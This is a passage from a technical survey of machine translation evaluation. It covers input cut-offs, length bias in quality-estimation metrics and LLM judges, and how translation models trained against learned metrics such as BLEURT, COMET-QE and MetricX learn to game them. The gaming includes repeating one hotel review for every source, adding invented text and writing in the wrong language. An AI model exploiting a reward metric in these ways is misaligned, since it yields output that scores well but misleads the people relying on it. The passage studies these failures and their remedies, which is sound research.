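An input cut-off can also give a good translation a low score. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) scored whole English–Korean documents from WMT 2025 with the largest xCOMET model, which accepts up to 512 tokens. The scores averaged about 0.16, whereas it usually gives single segments between 0.5 and 0.9. MetricX-24, which has a higher input limit, was less affected.

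Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to the cut-off, and their explanation fits the order of xCOMET's input. The candidate translation comes first, so a long one may leave little or no room for the source and the reference, and the metric has almost nothing to compare it with. But they didn't score the same documents with and without the cut-off, so the scores may instead be low because xCOMET handles very long input badly.

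If the cut-off is the cause, reranking with xCOMET would favour incomplete translations of long documents. A candidate that stops early leaves more room for the source and may get a normal score, while a complete one gets 0.16.

These scores were a by-product of an experiment on consistency. Kim and colleagues built documents in which each segment came from a randomly chosen translation system, so politeness or the spelling of a name could change from one sentence to the next. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ratings of individual segments, some shown alone and some with a whole document on screen. Segments in the mixed documents averaged 86.9 out of 100, and those in documents from a single system averaged 86.1. But when other raters were asked which of two passages came from one translator, they chose correctly in 87.3% of cases. The rating procedure therefore doesn't record an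 inconsistency that people can evidently notice.

None of the 14 automatic metrics clearly preferred the consistent documents either. Six of them score one segment at a time, so they can't detect inconsistencies between segments. The other eight score documents or groups of sentences, so their failure is more informative. The mixed documents kept all of the source content, so the experiment doesn't test omissions, but it does show that giving raters or metrics a whole document doesn't ensure that their scores reflect the document as a whole.

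### Translations cut off within a segment

Single segments usually fit within the input limit, so they show how a missing ending affects a metric's score when the limit cuts nothing off. In *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025) trained a reference-free COMET model and tested it on about 116,000 segments from WMT 2023. They kept roughly the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each translation and compared the model's score with the human rating of the complete translation. They also trained a second model, Partial COMET, on shortened translations, each labelled with the rating of the complete one. The table gives Pearson correlations.

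| Part of the translation in the input | Ordinary model | Partial COMET |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 0.097 | 0.210 |
| First 50% | 0.108 | 0.250 |
| First 75% | 0.155 | 0.283 |
| All | 0.327 | 0.318 |

The ordinary model loses more than half of its correlation when only the last quarter is missing. The cut evidently changes its scores by amounts that have little to do with the quality of the remaining text. Partial COMET reaches a correlation of 0.283 from the first three quarters, so a model that ignored the missing ending should have done about as well. Zouhar and colleagues expect the ordinary model's scores for unfinished translations to be too low, but a correlation doesn't show how far they fall, because it would stay the same if every score fell by the same amount.

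Partial COMET is meant for use while a system is still translating. A system working on 200 candidates can drop the weakest after a quarter of the text instead of finishing them. In such a test, Partial COMET was more likely than the ordinary model to keep the best candidates. It would be a poor choice for finished translations, because it was trained to overlook missing endings. It should give *The train to Graz leaves at nine today, but the* about the same score as the whole sentence. If a user mistook it for an ordinary QE metric, the score would not reveal the missing text, though the length ratio might.

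### Missing openings

An input cut-off can make a missing ending harder to detect than a missing opening. In the earlier example, with the 300-token source first and a joint limit of 512 tokens, the metric receives only the first 212 tokens of the 330-token translation. Removing the last 118 tokens leaves this input unchanged, so the score cannot drop. If the first 118 are removed instead, the metric receives the last 212 tokens of the translation, and the score may drop because the input is different.

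Within the input limit, it is less clear which missing sentences should lower the score more. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that human raters may pay too much attention to the beginning of a translation, which would help explain why Partial COMET does fairly well with only the first quarter. A metric trained on such ratings might also penalize a damaged opening more heavily. But the source is complete in all their tests, so part of the correlation with human ratings may come from how difficult the source is to translate.

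Their experiment removed only endings, so it can't settle the question. Wang and colleagues deleted sentences at random and averaged the results over all positions. When Juraska and colleagues shortened single sentences to train MetricX-24, they always cut the end, so the training data had fewer examples of missing openings than of missing endings.

A direct test would delete the first two sentences from one copy of a translation and the last two from another, then compare how far the scores fall. The deleted passages would need to be about equally long and equally important, since the opening of a news report often contains the main facts. Running the test on documents below the input limit and on longer ones would separate the metric's sensitivity to where the omission occurs from the effect of the cut-off.

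## Score differences caused by length alone

If a metric gives better scores to shorter text regardless of content, a translation that omits a sentence gains an advantage that may offset the penalty for the omission. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length on QE metrics by varying the length of translations while trying to keep their quality constant. Several of the researchers work at Google, which develops MetricX.

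### Good passages of growing length

The first experiment uses WMT24++, a collection of English documents that professionals translated and revised with the whole document in view. Zhang and colleagues treat these translations as free of errors. For ten target languages, including German, Japanese and Arabic, they took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long. They scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. If the translations have no errors, the score should stay the same as the passage gets longer. They left out documents whose five segments exceeded 500 tokens so that input cut-offs wouldn't distort the scores.

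MetricX-24, run without a reference, scored the five-segment passage lower than the first segment alone in 80.1% of 472 documents. The share ranged from 68.8% for Arabic to 90.7% for Japanese. The January 2026 version of the paper also reports how much the score dropped for four metrics, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of these metrics are language models that mark MQM errors, and a formula computes the score from those errors.

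| Metric | Drop from one segment to five, lowest and highest language pair |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24, no reference | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned to mark errors | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to mark errors | 1.8 to 8.5 |

A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale and a major error by 20, so MetricX-24's score falls as if the four added segments contained one or two minor errors. CometKiwi doesn't predict MQM errors, and its drop is presumably between 0.015 and 0.056 on its usual scale from 0 to 1.

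Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large to come from small flaws the translators left behind. Whether this is true depends on how good the translators were. One minor flaw in every second segment would be enough to explain even MetricX-24's largest drop.

Giving MetricX-24 a reference reduced the decline but didn't remove it. When the researchers inserted a major error into the first segment of German and Chinese translations, MetricX-24's score also changed less as they added further segments. A minor error made little difference.

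### Shorter and longer translations of one source

Reranking is affected if a metric prefers the shorter of two equally good translations of the same source. A score that falls with source length does no harm here, because every candidate has the same source. To test for this preference, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write five versions of each translation and asked it to preserve accuracy and fluency. They kept the shortest and the longest, and checked by hand that both were valid translations. A metric without a length preference should score the shorter one higher about half the time.

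The latest version of the paper compares six metrics. The last column counts each tie as half a win for the shorter candidate.

| Metric | Pairs | Shorter scored higher | Ties | Shorter, with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, no reference | 1,759 | 54.0% | 0.5% | 54.2% |
| CometKiwi | 1,759 | 55.3% | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| xCOMET-XL | 1,759 | 53.2% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 731 | 43.5% | 14.5% | 50.8% |
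| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 940 | 40.4% | 18.2% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 1,759 | 35.7% | 11.7% | 41.5% |

The three learned metrics score the shorter candidate higher in slightly more than half of the pairs. With 1,759 independent pairs, chance alone would rarely move this share more than 2.3 points from 50%, so the bias is probably real. The prompted language models don't show it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favours the longer candidate. The Llama and Qwen results are less reliable because these models often failed to answer in the required format, especially for long candidates.

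The averages are small partly because most pairs differ by fewer than 20 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also list results by language and length difference for two of the metrics. Adding these up over the ten languages gives the share of pairs in which the shorter candidate scored higher:

| Difference in length | MetricX-24, from English | CometKiwi, from English | MetricX-24, into English | CometKiwi, into English |
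|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 tokens | 53% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| 20 to 40 tokens | 59% | 47% | 54% | 69% |
| Over 40 tokens | 61% | 55% | 47% | 73% |

For translations into English, CometKiwi's preference for the shorter candidate is substantial once the candidates differ by 20 tokens. For translations from English it has no clear preference, while MetricX-24 shows the opposite pattern. Individual language pairs vary even more. In the middle row, CometKiwi scored the shorter candidate higher in 23 of 25 Korean–English pairs but in only 3 of 18 English–Hindi pairs. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this variation and how much a language pair's translations normally expand or shrink relative to the source.

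Part of the preference for shorter translations may be justified. A longer paraphrase can contain unnecessary words, and a careful reader might also choose the concise version. Checking that both translations are valid doesn't establish that they are equally good.

### How predicted errors add up

Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias in MetricX-24 to its training data. MQM penalties add up, so a longer text is less likely to get a perfect score. If 60% of segments are perfect and errors occur independently, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of five-segment passages are perfect. The researchers joined WMT segments into texts of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and perfect human scores became rarer as the texts grew. MetricX-24's predictions followed the same pattern. It had few long, error-free examples to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it learned to treat length itself as a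 sign of errors.

Results from the three public sizes of MetricX-24 support this explanation. For translations from English, the average preference for the shorter candidate was 51.6% with the smallest model and 54.7% with the largest, so a lack of capacity doesn't cause the bias. The explanation may not apply to CometKiwi, because its DA ratings are overall judgements rather than sums.

Ordinary uncertainty would also produce much of the decline in the first experiment. A model trained on squared error predicts an average when it can't distinguish perfect texts from flawed ones. Suppose that segments the model can't distinguish from perfect ones have 0.4 points of MQM errors on average. The best prediction is 0.4 for one segment and 2.0 for five. This difference lowers the score by 6.4 points on the 100-point scale, well within MetricX-24's range, although the predictions are right on average.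 The experiment contains only passages assumed to be perfect, so all of these predicted errors count as false.

### Dividing the penalties by length

The usual correction divides the sum of penalties by the translation's length. In this example, every sentence has 20 words and one minor error, which counts for 1 point (a major error counts for 5).

| Translation | Words | Sum of penalties | Penalties per 100 words |
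|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Five sentences | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Four of the five, omission overlooked | 80 | 4 | 5 |
| Four of the five, omission marked as a major error | 80 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Five sentences and an invented sixth, addition overlooked | 120 | 5 | 4.2 |

With the plain sum, five sentences look five times as bad as one, and an overlooked omission improves the score from 5 to 4. Dividing by the length of the translation removes both effects, but it doesn't penalise the overlooked omission, and it rewards padding because an invented sentence dilutes the errors in the others. Dividing by the length of the source would avoid rewarding padding.

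Several published scores divide the error penalties by the length of the text. *LQM* (2026), an error scheme based on linguistic categories, subtracts the penalties per 100 words from 100. WMT's 2023 QE task, as *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) describes it, subtracted the penalties per token from 1. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation by Tan, Zhu and colleagues, subtracts the penalties per 1,000 tokens from 100. Five minor errors in a text of 100 words, counted here as 100 tokens, give scores of 95, 0.95 and 50 respectively. The xCOMET formula of Guerreiro and colleagues doesn't divide by length.

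Zhang and colleagues built the division into training. Their version of MetricX learns to predict

D = R / |h|

where R is the human error score and |h| the length of the candidate. To produce an ordinary score, they multiply the prediction by the length again. The model's predicted error densities then had nearly the same distribution for short and long texts, as the human ones did. When the researchers repeated the first experiment, the decline became smaller for passages of more than three segments.

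Because this correction multiplies the predicted error density by the length, a longer passage still gets a higher error score than a shorter one with the same density. If the model predicts 0.5 points of errors per 100 tokens, a passage of 100 tokens gets 0.5 and one of 500 tokens gets 2.5. The shorter candidate therefore still ranks above the longer one. To remove that advantage, a reranking system would have to compare the densities themselves, which would again reward padding.

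The corrected model agrees with human ratings about as well as the original. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ranking whole systems and for ranking individual texts.

| Text length | Systems: original / corrected | Texts: original / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 86.89 / 87.76 | 58.81 / 58.87 |
| Up to 500 tokens | 87.22 / 87.66 | 66.38 / 65.45 |
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 86.62 / 86.57 | 71.55 / 70.67 |
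| Up to 2,000 tokens | 85.86 / 84.70 | 74.53 / 73.09 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the correction doesn't reduce agreement. However, accuracy on individual texts falls by 0.9 to 1.4 points at all three longer lengths, the lengths the correction was meant to improve. The losses are small, but nothing in these results suggests that removing the bias makes the metric better at judging long translations.

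Human scores depend on length too. According to *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the ESA procedure, longer segments receive lower scores on average. A rater's overall score also correlates better with the number of errors they marked than with that number divided by segment length. A metric that ignores length might therefore agree less with these raters.

### Language-model judges and long input

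Language models that mark errors have a different problem with length. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models judge the same WMT 2024 translations as single segments (averaging 103 tokens for source and translation together), whole documents (507 tokens) and groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

The models marked far fewer errors in a whole document than in its segments judged one by one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers for a document averaged about 300 tokens, while those for its separate segments totaled about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models tend to give short answers, since 99% of the replies in a large collection of chats had fewer than 516 tokens. Longer input also made GPT-4o and the smaller Claude model rank translation systems less accurately.

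This effect works in the opposite direction, because overlooked errors make a long translation look better than it is. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model marks an average of 0.4 errors in a single segment and 1.2 when it receives five segments together. The total rises, as it did for Zhang and colleagues, but it is still lower than the 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 errors that separate judgements would have found, as in Domhan and Zhu's experiment. The studies also used different models, and Zhang and colleagues' passages were much shorter than the groups of five documents.

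Showing the models five examples of similar length to the test text hardly helped. Two other remedies largely solved the problem:

- **Focus sentence prompting.** The model receives the whole source and translation but judges one sentence of the translation at a time. The number of errors it finds then depends much less on the length of the document.
- **Fine-tuning.** Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o on 43,307 human-annotated examples of all three lengths. It marked a steadier number of errors and kept its ranking accuracy high on long input.

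A serious weakness of focus sentence prompting is that it can't penalise the omission of an entire sentence, because the translation has no sentence for the model to judge at that point. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge this and therefore recommend fine-tuning where possible.

Tan and colleagues used focus sentence prompting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As safeguards, they computed BLEU for whole documents and planned to inspect any translation whose length ratio fell outside 0.8 to 1.2, but none did. This check would catch a translation that stops halfway, but a complete translation with a ratio of 1.1 could lose a quarter of its text and still pass, with a ratio of 0.825.

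### What an omission saves

All the candidate translations in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment were complete. The results show that a metric may give an incomplete translation a small advantage for being short, but not that the translation would score higher than a complete one. That also depends on how much the metric lowers the score for missing content.

If a metric predicts 0.4 points of errors for each sentence that looks flawless, leaving one out lowers the predicted total by 0.4 points. If the omission counts as a major error, it should add 5 points. The incomplete translation therefore scores better only if the metric adds less than 0.4 points for the omission, or 8% of the proper penalty. This length bias is far too small to matter in a metric that reliably detects missing sentences, but if a metric barely penalises them, the bias can determine which translation scores better,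 and in training it may favour shorter output.

Leaving out a sentence helps the score more when the sentence is difficult. A poor translation of it might contain a major and a minor error and lose 6 points, while omitting it would lose 5. Human MQM scores share this weakness with learned metrics if the rater marks the missing sentence as a single major error. Under the rules in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which adapted MQM for machine translation research, raters mark at most five errors per segment, partly to limit the effect of long segments. If a segment already has five major errors, a missing sentence that would count as another major error doesn't change its score.

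## Training translation systems against BLEURT and COMET-QE

A slight bias in a metric can become an obvious defect in a system trained on its scores. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (Stanojević, 2015) describes an early case involving BEER, a metric Stanojević had trained on human rankings of WMT systems. People making such rankings often preferred longer translations, since they could ignore extra information but not recover missing information. When he tuned a translation system on BEER, its output was about 15% longer than the reference translations, compared with 3% for a system tuned on BLEU.

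Stanojević's explanation also applies to later metrics. BEER was trained on rankings of finished translations from good systems, but tuning applies the metric to many other outputs the system could produce, which vary far more in quality. Stanojević used BEER to rank pairs of these candidates, then retrained it on those rankings. A system tuned on the new version produced translations 99.7% as long as the references.

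### Why training finds what testing misses

A test set is a fixed collection of translations, and most of the systems that produced them were not trained on the metric being tested. When a system is trained on the metric, it keeps producing new translations, and the metric's scores determine which ones it learns from.

Suppose one output in a thousand is broken in a way that the metric scores above any sound translation. Someone who reads 200 outputs will probably see no such case. Now the system writes eight candidates for each source, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains until it produces broken output as often as the kept examples contain it. A broken candidate wins whenever at least one of the eight is broken, so the share p of broken output becomes

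p′ = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

The share rises from 0.1% to 0.8% after one round, 6.2% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real systems copy their training examples less faithfully, so the process takes longer, but a defect can still be almost unnoticeable for several rounds and then appear in most translations.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the general effect on language models that follow instructions. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, either by keeping the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the change was

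R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where overoptimisation begins.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes, the first of which is noise. If a score is the true quality plus a random error of equal variance, a candidate that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Selecting by score then still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. The second cause is that optimisation leads to texts unlike those in the metric's training data, where its scores may no longer track quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to this second cause. More training data for the reward model reduced the problem. Since their judge was a model, the curve may look different with human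 judges.

### Minimum risk training

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used this effect to look for flaws in metrics. They began with small translation models for six directions, between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. Ordinary training first taught the models to give high probability to the words of the human reference. Then came minimum risk training, an older method that lowers the expected loss:

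R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y)

In this formula, x is the source, y is the reference and ŷ is a candidate translation. P is the probability that a model with weights θ produces ŷ, and Δ is a loss that grows as the metric's score falls. No model can list every possible translation, so Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates for each source, which they found with beam search, a method that builds several likely translations in parallel.

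Suppose there are only three candidates, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and metric scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.87. If the loss is 1 minus the score, the risk is

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.251

Moving 0.1 of probability from the first candidate to the third lowers the risk to 0.234, so training adjusts the weights to shift probability that way. The calculation is the same whether the third candidate is the best translation or one that the metric overrates.

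### One hotel review for every source

When Yan and colleagues trained the English–German model on BLEURT, its score rose by 15%, but its translations became useless. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and staff and contains the non-word *hilfehilfsbereit* (from *hilfsbereit*, "helpful"). It produced an almost identical review for another 386, so it translated 36% of the test sentences as one of these two reviews, regardless of what the sentences were about.

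BLEURT compares a candidate with a reference and doesn't receive the source. Yan and colleagues call the review a universal translation because it scores well against any reference:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| *123* | 0.869 |
| *a* | 0.897 |
| *May the sunshine always be with you.* | 0.834 |

A reference helps prevent high scores for broken translations only if the score depends on it. BLEU would be 0 in all three cases because the candidate and reference share no words. BLEURT doesn't require shared words. Its network learned to combine the two texts into one number, and for an unusual candidate that number may depend almost entirely on the candidate.

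The review probably came from the translation model's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. That would explain why the model could easily produce it, but not why BLEURT scores it so highly. Yan and colleagues suspect that artificial examples in BLEURT's own training data cause the high score, but they didn't test this.

When trained on BARTScore, which relies on a language model's probabilities, the German–English model failed differently, often writing *Mallorca!* over and over. Yan and colleagues note that such metrics tend to favour text that is easy to generate. They also tried a version based only on how probable the reference is given the candidate. The model trained on it learned a suffix that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

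The table shows how scores had changed when the metric used for training peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Direction | Trained on BLEURT: BLEURT | Trained on BLEURT: BLEU | Trained on BLEURT: COMET | Trained on BARTScore: BLEU | Trained on COMET: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% | −100.0% | −14.8% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% | −100.0% | −5.9% |
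| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | −100.0% | −12.2% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | −99.7% | −5.1% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | −98.0% | −7.1% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | −7.9% | −2.6% |

Training against BLEURT led to collapse in German and Chinese and partial collapse in Finnish, but not in English. Training against BARTScore led to collapse in every direction except Finnish–English. But for translation out of English, Yan and colleagues computed BARTScore from the source rather than a reference, so only the German–English and Chinese–English results show it failing even with a reference.

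Training on BLEU, BERTScore, COMET or UniTE (a learned metric similar to COMET) did not cause a collapse. When COMET or UniTE was the target, BLEU fell by 3% to 39%, which could partly reflect different wording. These results don't prove that the four metrics are safe. BLEURT reached its maximum after 100 to 550 steps in the directions into English, but after 5,750 in English–German. The shorter runs may simply have failed to find a universal translation. The COMET model also dated from 2020, before COMET-22.

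*SSR-Zero* (2025) also found no clear advantage in having a reference. Using COMET with a reference as the reward gave similar results to using CometKiwi without one, for Chinese–English translation in both directions.

### Mixed objectives and combined metrics

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English–German model. One was to keep some of the ordinary training:

L = λ · L_MRT + (1 − λ) · L_NLL

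L_MRT is the minimum risk loss, and L_NLL is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model gives the reference's words a low probability. L_NLL therefore penalizes a model that favors a hotel review over the reference. Results were best with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics improved. Stopping the original training before the collapse gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

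The other remedy was to train on two metrics at once, so that a translation had to score well on both. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse. With the combination of BLEURT and COMET, COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%.

To check for repeated output, the researchers calculated the entropy of the decoded sentences:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the output made up by sentence i. If all 3,003 outputs differ, H is 11.55, which is also the figure for the human references. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58, as if the model had only about 96 sentences and used them equally often. Both combinations restored 11.55. This check is useful against universal translations, but a system that invents a different false detail for every source would also reach 11.55.

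### COMET-QE as the reward

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained on scores from QE metrics. (The truncation tests on TED talks came from a different team, also led by a researcher named He.) Their method, reward-ranked fine-tuning or RAFT, repeats four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 source sentences.
2. Let the current translation model write eight candidates for each.
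3. Score all the candidates with the QE metric and keep the best one for each source.
4. Fine-tune the model on the 1,024 kept translations.

Llama-2-7B, a general language model, trained for 10 rounds, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages, trained for 20. Both had already had ordinary training on human translations. Over 20 rounds, the metric scored about 164,000 candidate translations, and the model learned from one in eight.

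In a Chinese–English example of what the metric can select, the reward is COMET-QE-DA, a version of COMET-QE trained on direct assessment (DA) ratings. Its scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Reward |
|---|---|
| *The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:* | 2.84 |
| The same, followed by five invented rules about drinking responsibly | 5.60 |
| A German translation | 4.58 |

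The first candidate is correct. If all three are among the eight, the model learns to add invented rules. Without the candidate that adds these rules, it would learn from the German one. The text ends with a colon, which often introduces a list, so a language model may well add such rules now and then. He et al. tracked the share of outputs with the wrong length or language during training and found that it could stay low through the early and middle rounds and then surge.

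The worst failures occurred with NLLB on the pairs with less training data, English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech. One model learned all four directions together. Each cell in the table gives three scores on a scale from 0 to 100: before RAFT, after RAFT, and after RAFT with the penalty described below.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 / 85.2 / 84.5 | 70.2 / 72.5 / 71.3 | 50.6 / 52.1 / 51.2 |
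| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 / 64.7 / 77.7 | 62.7 / 33.2 / 67.0 | 45.3 / 10.2 / 55.1 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 / 70.5 / 83.1 | 61.5 / 29.7 / 70.3 | 36.6 / 10.2 / 49.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 / 73.8 / 72.0 | 43.4 / 30.1 / 55.1 | 25.7 / 10.3 / 43.3 |
| Average | 71.2 / 73.6 / 79.3 | 59.4 / 41.4 / 65.9 | 39.5 / 20.7 / 49.8 |

With plain RAFT, average COMET rose by 2.4 points while average BLEURT fell by 18.0. He and colleagues read the output and found severe off-target errors. COMET here is the reference-based COMET-22 model, so again a reference didn't prevent the mistake. But the rise in average COMET came mostly from a 16.5-point gain in Czech–Ukrainian, and COMET fell in two of the three directions that collapsed.

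English–Ukrainian translation improved on all three metrics, so the same reward can help one translation direction and ruin another within a single model. The starting model may explain part of this, since it was already poor at Czech–Ukrainian and broken candidates were probably not rare when training began.

### A penalty for length and language

As a remedy, He and colleagues check every candidate for the two kinds of error that they had seen most often:

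r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P, if |y|/|x| lies outside [L, U] or y is in the wrong language

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y), otherwise

Here r is the QE score, |y|/|x| is the length ratio in tokens, and P is infinitely large. The limits L and U depend on the language pair and enclose the most frequent 50% of length ratios in the human translations used for training. A language identification program checks the language. In the whisky example, the additions make the second candidate too long and the third is in German, so the correct translation has the highest score, 2.84.

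This rule is strict, since about half of those human translations would fail it. That matters less in RAFT, which needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight. The same limits would reject far too many good translations if they were used to filter finished ones.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with three QE metrics. COMET-QE-MQM had further training on MQM ratings, and UniTE scored candidates from the source alone. The high-resource pairs were English-German and English-Chinese. The table gives the change in average BLEURT compared with the model before RAFT, first without the penalty and then with it.

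| Reward | Llama, high-resource | NLLB, high-resource | Llama, low-resource | NLLB, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE-DA | +2.1 / +2.7 | +0.5 / +1.9 | +11.0 / +10.9 | −18.0 / +6.6 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | +2.9 / +3.3 | +7.7 / +8.2 | +2.9 / +6.2 | −7.5 / +6.2 |
| UniTE, source only | +1.8 / +2.5 | −0.2 / −0.7 | +10.0 / +10.4 | −19.2 / +6.4 |

Without the penalty, BLEURT ended lower in 4 of the 12 settings. With it, only NLLB on high-resource pairs with UniTE as the reward got worse. He et al. suspect that errors unrelated to length or language caused that decline. Several other runs improved for a while and then got worse, so stopping early could have prevented their decline. In the most severe case, BLEURT fell from the start of training.

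How well the penalty works also depends on the training method. When He and colleagues used minimum risk training with a QE reward, the version without the penalty overoptimised the reward, and training with the penalty was unstable.

Hallucinations of normal length in the right language pass both checks, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The hotel review that Yan and colleagues found is in German and has 29 words. The penalty would probably reject it as a translation of a five-word sentence, but accept it as a translation of many English sentences of about 30 words. Translations with short omissions can also pass.

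### One learned metric as a witness against another

The evidence for these collapses comes from other metrics' scores and the researchers' own reading of the output. The QE metrics, COMET and BLEURT all learned from WMT's human ratings, so they may overrate the same texts. He and colleagues suggest that COMET missed so much of the damage partly because it is especially similar to COMET-QE. They used BLEURT as their main measure, but it also has serious flaws. The hotel review scored at least 0.834 on BLEURT-20, while the best English–German system of WMT 2022 averaged 0.779 on the same model. If training on COMET-QE had led to a text that BLEURT also overrates, the results would have looked like a success. Yan and colleagues concede that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

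chrF is a more independent witness because it learned nothing from human ratings. In the low-resource NLLB experiment it fell from 39.5 to 20.7, which supports BLEURT's verdict. In three directions it ended near 10, and rewording alone can hardly explain such a low score.

Smaller declines are harder to interpret. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, had already trained systems on BLEURT, only for translation into English, and saw no collapse. For Japanese–English, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, but crowd workers who compared 50 translations with those of the original model noticed almost no difference. In comparisons where a majority agreed, they judged the new version to cover more of the meaning in 22% of cases and less in 20%, and to preserve the meaning better in 26% and worse in 29%.

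Across three language pairs, coverage was better in 23% of comparisons and worse in 17%. These judgements are also weak evidence, because the samples were small and the workers mostly compared the translations with a reference instead of the source. But they show that a lower BLEU score doesn't necessarily mean a translation has become worse.

He et al. asked professional translators to compare the penalised Llama model with the same model before RAFT. The translators saw the source and judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. This is the best evidence that a QE reward can help in training, since it doesn't depend on another metric. But the percentages include ties, so they don't show how often the translation improved. No translator rated the model trained without the penalty, the NLLB models or the low-resource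 languages, where the largest gains and losses occurred.

The same doubt arises when a metric is used only to choose among finished translations. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that human raters didn't confirm the gains shown by the metric used for choosing and by related metrics.

Both collapse studies used models and metrics that are now old. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained NLLB-200-1.3B using the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE as the reward, with a penalty for large departures from the original model. LaBSE measures how similar the source and translation are in meaning. A variant of chrF rose for all 13 languages, by up to 5.03 points. For Yoruba, however, it rose by only 0.12 while COMET-22 fell by 0.006, and they suspect reward hacking. They credit LaBSE with guarding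 against fluent but unfaithful translations, but a multilingual similarity score may not catch output in the wrong language. *Mending the Holes* (2026) uses MetricX-24 as the reward and adds separate checks for word alignment and language.

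## Training language models against MetricX in 2026

In *Mending the Holes*, Yifeng Liu and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used MetricX-24 as a reward to train language models. One of the trained models wrote in the wrong language more than 90% of the time, even though MetricX-24 should be a safer reward than BLEURT or COMET-QE because Google trained it on artificial omissions, empty lines and unrelated translations.

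They wanted to improve translation into languages that have few human translations to learn from. Their training data contained only source sentences, taken from news in 22 languages, so they needed a reward that didn't require reference translations. They selected 1,016 translation directions in which the starting model was neither very poor nor already good, and used 250 sentences for each.

### Comparing eight translations of one sentence

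The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several translations of the same sentence, eight in this case, and each one gets a reward r. The advantage A of translation k compares its reward with the rest of the group:

A_k = (r_k − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of four translations gets MetricX scores of −4, −4, −3 and −1, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63.

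If all four scores were 10 points lower, the advantages would be the same. GRPO therefore reinforces a broken translation that scores better than the other translations of that sentence, even if its score is poor. RAFT trained the model only on the best of eight candidates, whereas GRPO also suppresses candidates that score below the average, so correct translations that the metric underrates become rarer.

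GRPO restrains changes to the model in two ways, but neither prevented the collapse. It limits how much a single update can gain from changing a translation's probability, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original version. Liu and colleagues gave this penalty a small weight, 0.01.

### Five kinds of bad output

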